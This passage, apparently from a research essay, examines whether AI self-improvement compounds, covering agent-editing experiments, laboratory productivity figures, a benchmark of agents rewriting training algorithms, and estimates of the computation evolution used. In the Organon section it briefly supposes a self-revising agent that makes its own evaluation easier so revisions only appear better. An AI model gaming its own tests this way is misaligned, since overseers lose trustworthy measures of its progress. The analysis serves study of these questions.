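The gain may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix even that in 50 attempts, so almost any competent editor would look good by comparison. The comparison also counted attempts rather than computation, and an editor that reads its own notes may use more tokens per attempt.

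A longer experiment gave a weaker result. Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep editing themselves while they worked on the grading task. After 200 iterations, the programs with earlier experience reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have given the first group a head start that the second group nearly made up. If each improvement in the improver had led to bigger ones, the gap should have grown, though a ceiling on task scores could hide that. The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

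### Organon and AIDE²

*Organon* (2026) goes further by letting an agent revise the rules of its evolutionary search for scientific discoveries while the search is running. The agent can also revise the tools it uses to diagnose its own limitations and the procedures it uses to choose and test later revisions. Investigations already in progress continue and the archive is kept, so new rules can draw on evidence collected under the old ones.

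An agent with that much freedom is harder to judge. If it changes how it tests its revisions, a later revision may look better only because the test is easier. Showing a recursive gain in *Organon* would therefore require an outside measure that the agent can't edit. One suitable measure would be the transfer test from the hyperagents work, applied to search procedures frozen at an early and a late stage. An agent that can rewrite every part of its improver could improve recursively, but it might also make edits that don't help.

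In July 2026, the company Weco AI made a stronger public claim, describing its system AIDE² as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works, according to the technology blog Noqta. AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent writes and tests programs for machine learning and other problems, then debugs or refines the promising ones. The outer loop rewrites the research agent and, according to a company profile by AI Engineer, selects among the rewrites under fixed evaluation budgets, so that a new version can't win simply by running more tests.

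Weco's experts had spent two years hand-tuning one agent's *harness*, the code around the language model. After eight days without human help, the rewritten agent outperformed that one. The result is impressive if it holds up, but it has had no independent review, and Weco sells a research agent based on the same approach. Eight days of computing and two years of tuning are also different kinds of work, so their durations are a poor guide to what either cost.

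The comparison with a hand-tuned harness is evidence that the outer loop can build a better research agent. The fixed editor in the DGM experiments also did this, up to a point. Recursive improvement requires the new agent to be better at building agents. One of the inner loop's tasks is designing harnesses, so progress on that task could carry over to building agents. Weco could test this by putting first the original agent and then the rewritten one in charge of the outer loop and comparing the gains.

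## Do the improvements compound?

Even if a rewritten agent proves better at building agents, the gain it produces may be larger or smaller than the one before. Suppose that an improvement of size g makes possible a further one of size r × g, which makes possible one of size r² × g, and so on. If r is below 1, the gains shrink and the total approaches

g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before and the total grows without limit. The table shows the running total, in per cent, when the first gain is 1%.

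| r | After 5 gains | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | None |

With r at 0.9, the improvement is recursive and the gains add up to ten times the first, but they still run out. The cases are also hard to tell apart early on. After three gains, the total is 2.7 times the first gain if r is 0.9 and 3.3 times if r is 1.1, a difference noisy measurements could easily hide. And r may not stay constant, so growth that begins with r above 1 can run out later.

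### A 1% saving in training time

Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's variants, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the system sped up the training of its successors. The size of r depends on how much this saving helps later research.

A research project might take 100 days, with 60 for training runs, 20 for writing code and 20 for choosing experiments and interpreting them. Making training 1% faster would shorten the project by 0.6 days, so a year would have room for 3.67 projects instead of 3.65. If each project finds another 1% saving, the extra 0.02 of a project adds a saving of about 0.02%, and r over that year is 0.02. If each project found a 20% saving instead, r would be about 0.4, so the same 1% speedup is worth much more to a laboratory that is already making fast progress.

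*Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, agents that write code ten times as fast reduce the project from 100 days to 82, a speed-up of 1.22. Another tenfold improvement in coding saves only 1.8 more days, and even instant coding leaves 80 days of other work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same effect inside the company, where human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code.

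The limit rises if agents also speed up review, experiments and the choice of what to try. Until they do, a very large gain in one part of research can produce only a small gain overall.

### What holds r down

Experiments are the most obvious constraint. An agent that proposes ten times as many ideas must still test them on the available chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in large training runs, so they may be of little use until the laboratory has more chips.

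Ideas also tend to become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Some improvements have a fixed limit. A kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however good the search is.

The evaluator is another constraint, because agents improve fastest at work that a program can score. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In their model, the narrow capabilities can accelerate while the broad ones do not.

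Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and those make the next models better. This could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not sustain it, though building data centres takes longer than editing code.

### Estimating r

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They measure *algorithmic efficiency* by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. In the simplest version of their model, acceleration is self-sustaining when

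return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

This product corresponds to r because it gives the effect of a gain after one pass around the loop. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and set the last term at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

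The available evidence suggests about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave engineers no clear benefit when it came out in early 2025. Anthropic's researchers later estimated that Claude had quadrupled their output, which works out to 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. That would make r about 0.6, so feedback would slightly more than double the effect of an initial gain.

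The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures what people produce, but research also depends on computing. The true r could therefore be lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point, above the threshold.

The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, so even 9% would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their central estimate is below 1, but the data are too weak to give much confidence in it.

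### Agents that rewrite training algorithms

A better training algorithm would help every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can design such algorithms. It used ten research projects, including fine-tuning a coding model and pruning unneeded weights from a language model. An agent had four hours and one chip to rewrite each project's algorithm. The new code then ran from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent could not access scored the resulting model. On the benchmark's scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

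Six models, tested at various settings, made 290 attempts in all. The average score was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent ended with an algorithm that was worse than the original or did not work.

Two tasks account for most of the average gain, which would be about 0.12 without them. One was pruning, where the original algorithm was easy to beat. In the other, a model learned to solve board puzzles, and some agents got a perfect score by generating the best moves and training the model to copy them. This was sensible, but it works only where a program can find the right answers. On the task of fine-tuning the coding model, only 2 of 29 attempts beat the original, by 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points.

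Of the 263 submissions whose changes could be classified, 141 changed only settings such as training length or learning step size. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by rewriting the error it tries to reduce. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Stronger models made such changes more often, so this gap does not measure how much the changes themselves helped.

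Comparing these scores with those of the original algorithms is more useful than measuring their distance from 1, because no algorithm may be able to reach a perfect result in 12 hours. The comparison shows that agents in mid-2026 could sometimes improve a training algorithm but often failed. The experiment did not measure r, since nobody used the improved algorithms to train another agent. Agents also had time for only a few tests each. The typical OpenAI agent ran 16 at the highest effort setting, while an evolutionary search may run thousands.

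### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic has published the most detail. According to the company, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Another estimate, of a fourfold gain in output, comes from a survey of 130 employees, who had to guess how much they would have done without AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviews an earlier Anthropic report, recommends larger surveys with different framing and more detailed answer options, along with other kinds of evidence.

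Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these are not speed-ups of real training runs, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

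Claude's results are weaker on choosing what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice, and a Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of them. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This fits the idea that progress is fastest where the goal and the evaluator are already in place.

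In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the earlier figure at 1% in March. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

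The ratings came from Claude itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

The growing share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the tasks that Claude now leads once took 26% of the time and now took none, the work overall would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real speed-up could be higher, because AI also collaborates on most of the remaining work, or lower, because the tasks that Claude leads still take time.

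OpenAI has published a chart of what its researchers spend on agents, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August (Willison, 2026). This shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that OpenAI is willing to pay for them. But spending is an input to research, so it does not show how much faster the research went.

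Google DeepMind has made the most direct claim but given the fewest numbers. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in November 2026 that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped speed up Gemini's development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), a German report, adds that agents directly control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini, which they use to test hypotheses and to build and train experimental models. People still have a role, and no automatic process produces the next Gemini.

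Google did not say what share of the computing the agents control. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk points out in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) that the interview also left out the size of the improvement and the full training process. As Sunehag warned, acceleration alone is not evidence of recursion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, and that spending could also explain faster progress.

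### How much of this is evolutionary search?

The improvements probably compound very little. The laboratories' figures mostly describe agents that write code and run experiments for researchers. Such agents can work without a population, an archive or any rule for selecting parents, and Google has not said how its agents choose their experiments, so the figures don't show whether improvements from evolutionary search compound. AIDE² does search with an outer loop, but its results don't settle the question either.

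We can at least work out what one turn of the loop would require. Each evolved candidate in the earlier example cost 5 cents, of which 4.8 cents paid for running the language model. If AlphaEvolve found a kernel that made the model 10% cheaper to run, each candidate would cost 4.52 cents, and $50 would pay for 1,106 candidates instead of 1,000. For r to reach 1 within that budget, the additional 106 candidates would have to find another saving of about 10%. That is unlikely if the first 1,000 have already found the easy changes. A model that wrote better variants could help much more, because it would improve every candidate rather than add a few more.

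## How much computation did natural evolution use?

Since natural evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, a computer that could repeat all of its testing might get the same result without any better ideas about how to build a mind. This makes the computation that evolution used a rough ceiling on what blind search would need. (The argument also assumes that Earth was not exceptionally lucky, and it leaves out the cost of simulating a world for the animals to live in.)

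The ceiling is a total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. Some published estimates are speeds instead, measured in FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds does 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### Counting neurons

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) counted neurons instead of animals because testing an animal's intelligence probably means simulating its brain. Single-celled organisms such as bacteria far outnumber animals, but they have no brains to simulate.

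About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, together they have about 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. The estimate for insect neurons is probably too high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand each. Humans hardly affect the total, because the people alive before agriculture had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

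They then imagined replaying a billion years of evolution in one year, which means running every neuron a billion times faster than in life:

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOP/s per neuron

The last term depends on how detailed the simulation needs to be. The figures in the right-hand columns of this table are products of the published inputs and were not themselves published.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
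|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments per neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end is a thousand times too small. A value of 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, far below any figure they list.

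Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough also fits 10³⁴ better than 10³¹. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, which would just about reach 10³¹ FLOP/s.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the published range corresponds to totals of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, and the corrected range starts at 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. A ten-year run would need the same total computation at a tenth of the speed.

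### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It compares the computation needed for training with six biological quantities. The largest, called the evolution anchor, is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons.

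She put the first neurons at about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the population she used nematodes, tiny worms that number around 10²¹. One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and she credited each worm with 10,000 FLOP/s. The calculation is then

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Counting humans would barely change the estimate of total computation, which treats the average ancestor as a worm. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the 10²⁵ for the nematodes, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

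Cotra's total is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the agreement is partly luck. Her figure for the human brain works out to about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, while they use only 1 for their low end. Her sum also leaves out insects. If the 10²⁴ insect neurons each needed as much computation as a human neuron, insects alone would raise the total to about 10⁴⁴ FLOP. That is probably too high, because human neurons have unusually many connections, but it shows how easily the estimate can change by a factor of a thousand.

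She had spent less time on this anchor than on the others, and she gave it a wide spread, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. She noted that the true amount of computation could be higher if a simulation had to include the precursors of neurons, or if simulating the DNA of the earliest animals took more computation than simulating their few neurons.

Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast. She separately gave about a 10% chance that 2020 methods would need even more computation than this anchor implies. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

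### Counting sunlight

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has written about both AI forecasting and this anchor, avoided the problem of pricing a neuron by starting from energy. *Landauer's principle* in physics sets a minimum cost for erasing one bit of information:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. If we know how much energy life had available, we can calculate the largest number of bits it could have erased. Wolpert (2016) discusses how sunlight limits the rate at which life on Earth can process information.

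Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so that energy is enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil then made four reductions to this number.

| Reason for the reduction | Factors of ten removed |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation takes 100 to 1,000 erasures | 2 to 3 |
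| Real physical systems work far above the minimum cost | 4 to 5 |
| Most of the energy plays no part in evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 |

Together these lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil used 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. In the discussion under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he agrees that the Landauer bound is very loose, but argues that a loose bound is much easier to justify for a physical process we don't understand well.

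Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the upper bound based on Landauer's limit by using human efficiency instead. They assumed that a joule used by a person produces more computation than the average joule reaching Earth, so applying the human rate to all that energy should still give an upper bound. One version divides the energy in a person's food by the number of operations the brain performs. The other counts only the energy the brain uses. The upper bounds were 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using food energy and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using brain energy, both slightly below Cotra's estimate.

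Those results are hard to reconcile with the method. A human body uses about 100 watts and a brain about 20. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules by the food method and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ by the brain method. A billion years of Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10³³ joules, which is enough for 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP by the food method and 2 × 10⁴⁷ by the brain method. Both totals are more than a million times the published bounds.

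Ahuja and Schmidt may have assumed much less energy or a much slower brain. They may also have left the billion years out of part of the calculation, since a single year of energy gives 4 × 10³⁷ and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to their best guesses of 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷. They released the work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, so 10⁴⁰ is not a reliable upper limit.

If we reduce the brain method's 2 × 10⁴⁷ as Erdil does, to exclude energy that plays no part in evolution, we get between 2 × 10⁴⁴ and 2 × 10⁴⁵, close to his own figure. This range is consistent with Cotra's 10⁴¹, because an energy bound covers all the information processing life could have done, and nervous systems did only part of it.

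The brain's computing speed is also uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared four ways of estimating it, and Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Moving from one end of this range to the other could change the brain-energy estimate by a factor of more than a billion.

### The distance from today's training runs

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one of the largest published figures for a real training run. Newer models have probably used more. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so training compute grew about fourfold a year between the two. The table assumes slightly faster growth of fivefold a year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

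| Estimate of evolution's computation | Total (FLOP) | Factors of ten above 5 × 10²⁶ | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, published low end | 3 × 10³⁸ | 11.8 | 17 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, food | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 13.6 | 19 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain energy | 6 × 10⁴⁰ | 14.1 | 20 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 14.3 | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 14.8 | 21 |
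| Erdil | 10⁴⁵ | 18.3 | 26 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 24.9 | 36 |

If the largest run today is ten times the size of Grok 4's, every entry in the last column falls by only about a year and a half. The entries depend more on the assumption that fivefold growth can continue for two decades.

The growth probably can't continue at this rate, because much of it has come from buying more chips and running them for longer. If computers improved only at the rate that Shulman and Bostrom reported, tenfold every 6.7 years, closing the gap to Cotra's figure would take about 96 years. The rest of the growth has to come from larger budgets. If a run costs $500 million now and spending rises 3.5-fold a year to make up the difference, then within about ten years one run would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year.

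Electricity supply becomes a limit at about the same time. A current AI chip does very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 1,000 watts, including cooling, so each operation takes about 10⁻¹² joules. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses 5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 140 gigawatt-hours. If the computation per run grew fivefold every year for eight years at the same efficiency, a single run would use more electricity than the world now generates in a year.

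More efficient chips would delay this, but perhaps not for long. One commenter on Erdil's post calculated that a then-new graphics chip used about 200 times the minimum energy for reliable switching, or about 20 times if that minimum includes unavoidable losses in the wires. Even a 200-fold improvement would add just over three years. The largest run would then use roughly 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, almost seven orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate.

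New power stations could raise that limit, but 10⁴¹ FLOP at present efficiency would take 10²⁹ joules, about 25,000 years of Earth's entire energy budget. Simulating evolution in full is therefore infeasible today, unless designers find a way to skip most of the computation.

### Can a ceiling help with prediction?

Yudkowsky rejected forecasts of this kind altogether. His imaginary dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the human brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. The hardware arrived in 2008, close to his prediction, but human-level AI did not.

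Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know, and that almost nothing is known about how the two are related. A builder who understood minds well could use less computation than a brain does. Neurons usually fire fewer than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps in sequence, each using the result of the last. He also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy physically required for its computation. Evolution's total is an even less direct guide to what such a builder would need, because it measures how much computation an unguided process took to produce a brain that is itself inefficient.

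This is a strong objection to using 10⁴¹ FLOP as a prediction, but Cotra and Erdil both treat evolution's computation as closer to an upper limit. Erdil writes in the discussion of his post that AI might need that much computation but could also need far less. An upper limit is still informative to someone who thought that human-level AI might take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

Cotra's estimate is little help in predicting dates, however. If someone is sure that the required amount of computation lies between today's largest runs and her estimate, and spreads their belief evenly over the 14.3 factors of ten in between, then each year of fivefold growth in computation has about a 5% chance of reaching it. That forecast depends mostly on the choice to spread the belief evenly, since Cotra's estimate supplies only the upper end of the range.

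A ceiling on the computation needed also applies only to a method that would work. Ahuja and Schmidt illustrate Yudkowsky's view with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts. No amount of computation would have turned it into a modern language model. Evolution's success is evidence about evolutionary search in a rich world, but much weaker evidence that 2020-style neural networks would succeed with the same number of operations. Cotra put the chance that they would succeed with that many operations or fewer at about 90%, but she had to argue for this from the progress of machine learning.

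That progress also shows that total computation predicts ability poorly. The largest language models can write software, yet training them took only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On Cotra's figures, the animals alive at any moment, mostly worms, did that much computation every 50 seconds, which is too short a time for evolution to produce a comparable ability. Gradient training gets far more from each operation than selection does, and it starts from text written by people, whose abilities had already evolved.

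Cotra's overall forecast, which gave most of its weight to anchors that required less computation, centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judges that date no longer plausible and says most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, though it finds that many of her assumptions held up well. An earlier date would not show that 10⁴¹ is wrong as a ceiling for blind search, because nobody is trying to build AI by replaying evolution.

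## Does our own evolution show that simulated evolution would succeed?

The computation that evolution used is an upper limit on the computation blind search would need only if Earth was a fairly ordinary place for intelligence to evolve. If almost every planet with life gets no further than worms, one replay of Earth's history would probably get no further either. Anyone who argues from evolution to AI therefore needs a reason to think that we were not just lucky. The fact that intelligence evolved here is much weaker evidence against luck than it seems.

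### The argument and its two versions

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people managed it, and engineers then overtook these animals within a few decades. He thought that anything evolution has made can't be impossibly hard to design, and that AI researchers mainly lacked computing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an early reader of his work disagreed, doubting that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the computing power. The reader suspected that existing computers would be powerful enough for AI if someone programmed them well enough.

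In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, we can produce AI within centuries. Engineers should be much faster than evolution because they have foresight. Chalmers noted that critics could say evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. He responded by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that these critics would have to reject the first one. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle how lucky evolution was.

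Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two arguments that people tend to conflate. Both start from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence and infer that evolutionary processes can do so without extraordinary luck, but they differ in the steps that follow.

| | Further premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from problem difficulty | What is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably solve such a problem before long | Engineers will build human-level AI, by whatever method |
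| Argument from evolutionary algorithms | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat all the relevant selection on a human timescale | Simulated evolution will produce human-level AI |

The argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if an enormous amount of computation is available or designers can find very large savings. The argument from problem difficulty doesn't have this requirement, but it does require separate evidence that engineers are good at this kind of problem. Someone confident enough of that wouldn't need to mention evolution. Neither argument works if evolution succeeded on Earth by a fluke.

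### Why our existence is weak evidence

If a universe had a million planets with life, intelligence might evolve on 500,000 of them (the Easy version) or on five (the Hard version). Shulman and Bostrom use a far more extreme hard case, in which intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

In either universe, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, because there are no civilisations on planets where it didn't. Because of this *observation selection effect*, we can't treat Earth as a random sample of planets with life.

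In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could exist on a planet without bats or dolphins, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't find it here. Its presence on Earth is therefore evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The presence of human intelligence is not the same kind of evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

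Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist, in proportion to their number. Suppose that we start by thinking Easy and Hard are equally likely, that all civilisations are the same size, and that the reference class is everyone who lives in one.

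| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations | 500,000 | 5 |
| Share that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Odds under the Self-Sampling Assumption | 1 | 1 |
| Odds under the Self-Indication Assumption | 100,000 | 1 |

The probability of Easy stays at 50% with the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, but rises to 99.999% with the Self-Indication Assumption.

The main objection to the Self-Sampling Assumption is that nothing determines the reference class. Shulman and Bostrom describe a coin toss in which heads creates ten people and tails creates 1,000, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in room 7. If the reference class is everyone, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because all the people created by heads are in the first ten rooms but only 1% of those created by tails are. If the class includes only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, heads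 and tails remain equally likely. The Self-Indication Assumption avoids this problem because it makes heads and tails equally likely whichever class you choose.

The Self-Indication Assumption also has a problem, because it can overwhelm almost any evidence. Even if biologists found that Shulman and Bostrom's hard case was a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, a believer in the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. A believer who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in one. It seems wrong to learn so much about biology and cosmology just from the fact that we exist.

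Even this assumption favours a moderate difficulty over the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence arose quickly on nearly every planet, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and another civilisation might have colonised Earth before we evolved. A moderate difficulty is still good enough for the evolutionary arguments. People who reject the assumption have to look at the biological evidence.

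### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that we find intelligence in our own line of descent, so clever animals in other lines are better evidence. When separate lines evolve similar abilities independently, biologists call it *convergent evolution*.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and our last common ancestor with elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without being trained to, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

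Scientific American's *The Mind of an Octopus* (2019) describes octopuses and their relatives as an entirely independent experiment in evolving large brains. Their laboratory results are mixed. Octopuses can learn to unscrew a jar, even from the inside, but the article reports that they learn such tasks slowly.

On the Self-Sampling Assumption, these animals count against the idea that it takes extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to something like a crow's. Shulman lists three remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. The step from crows or chimpanzees to humans may be the hard one. Or the common ancestor may, by great luck, have had a nervous system that evolution could easily extend.

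Eyes show how that last possibility could work. They evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Eyes might be easy to evolve with opsins and nearly impossible without them. Similarly, all the clever animals inherited neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom count as having evolved only once, so the repeated evolution of intelligence is no evidence about how hard neurons were to evolve.

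An octopus's brain might also be a dead end. Chess programs beat people, but their methods don't extend easily to other tasks, and an octopus's way of solving problems may have similar limits that we can't see from its behaviour.

We know of no other species with human-level intelligence, but this may not mean that the last stage of evolving it is hard. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and may have helped drive the Neanderthals extinct. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily.

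### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, noticed that humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than this, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically took about as long, the match would be a strange coincidence. Carter thought the most plausible explanation was that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Almost every planet would then run out of time before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late.

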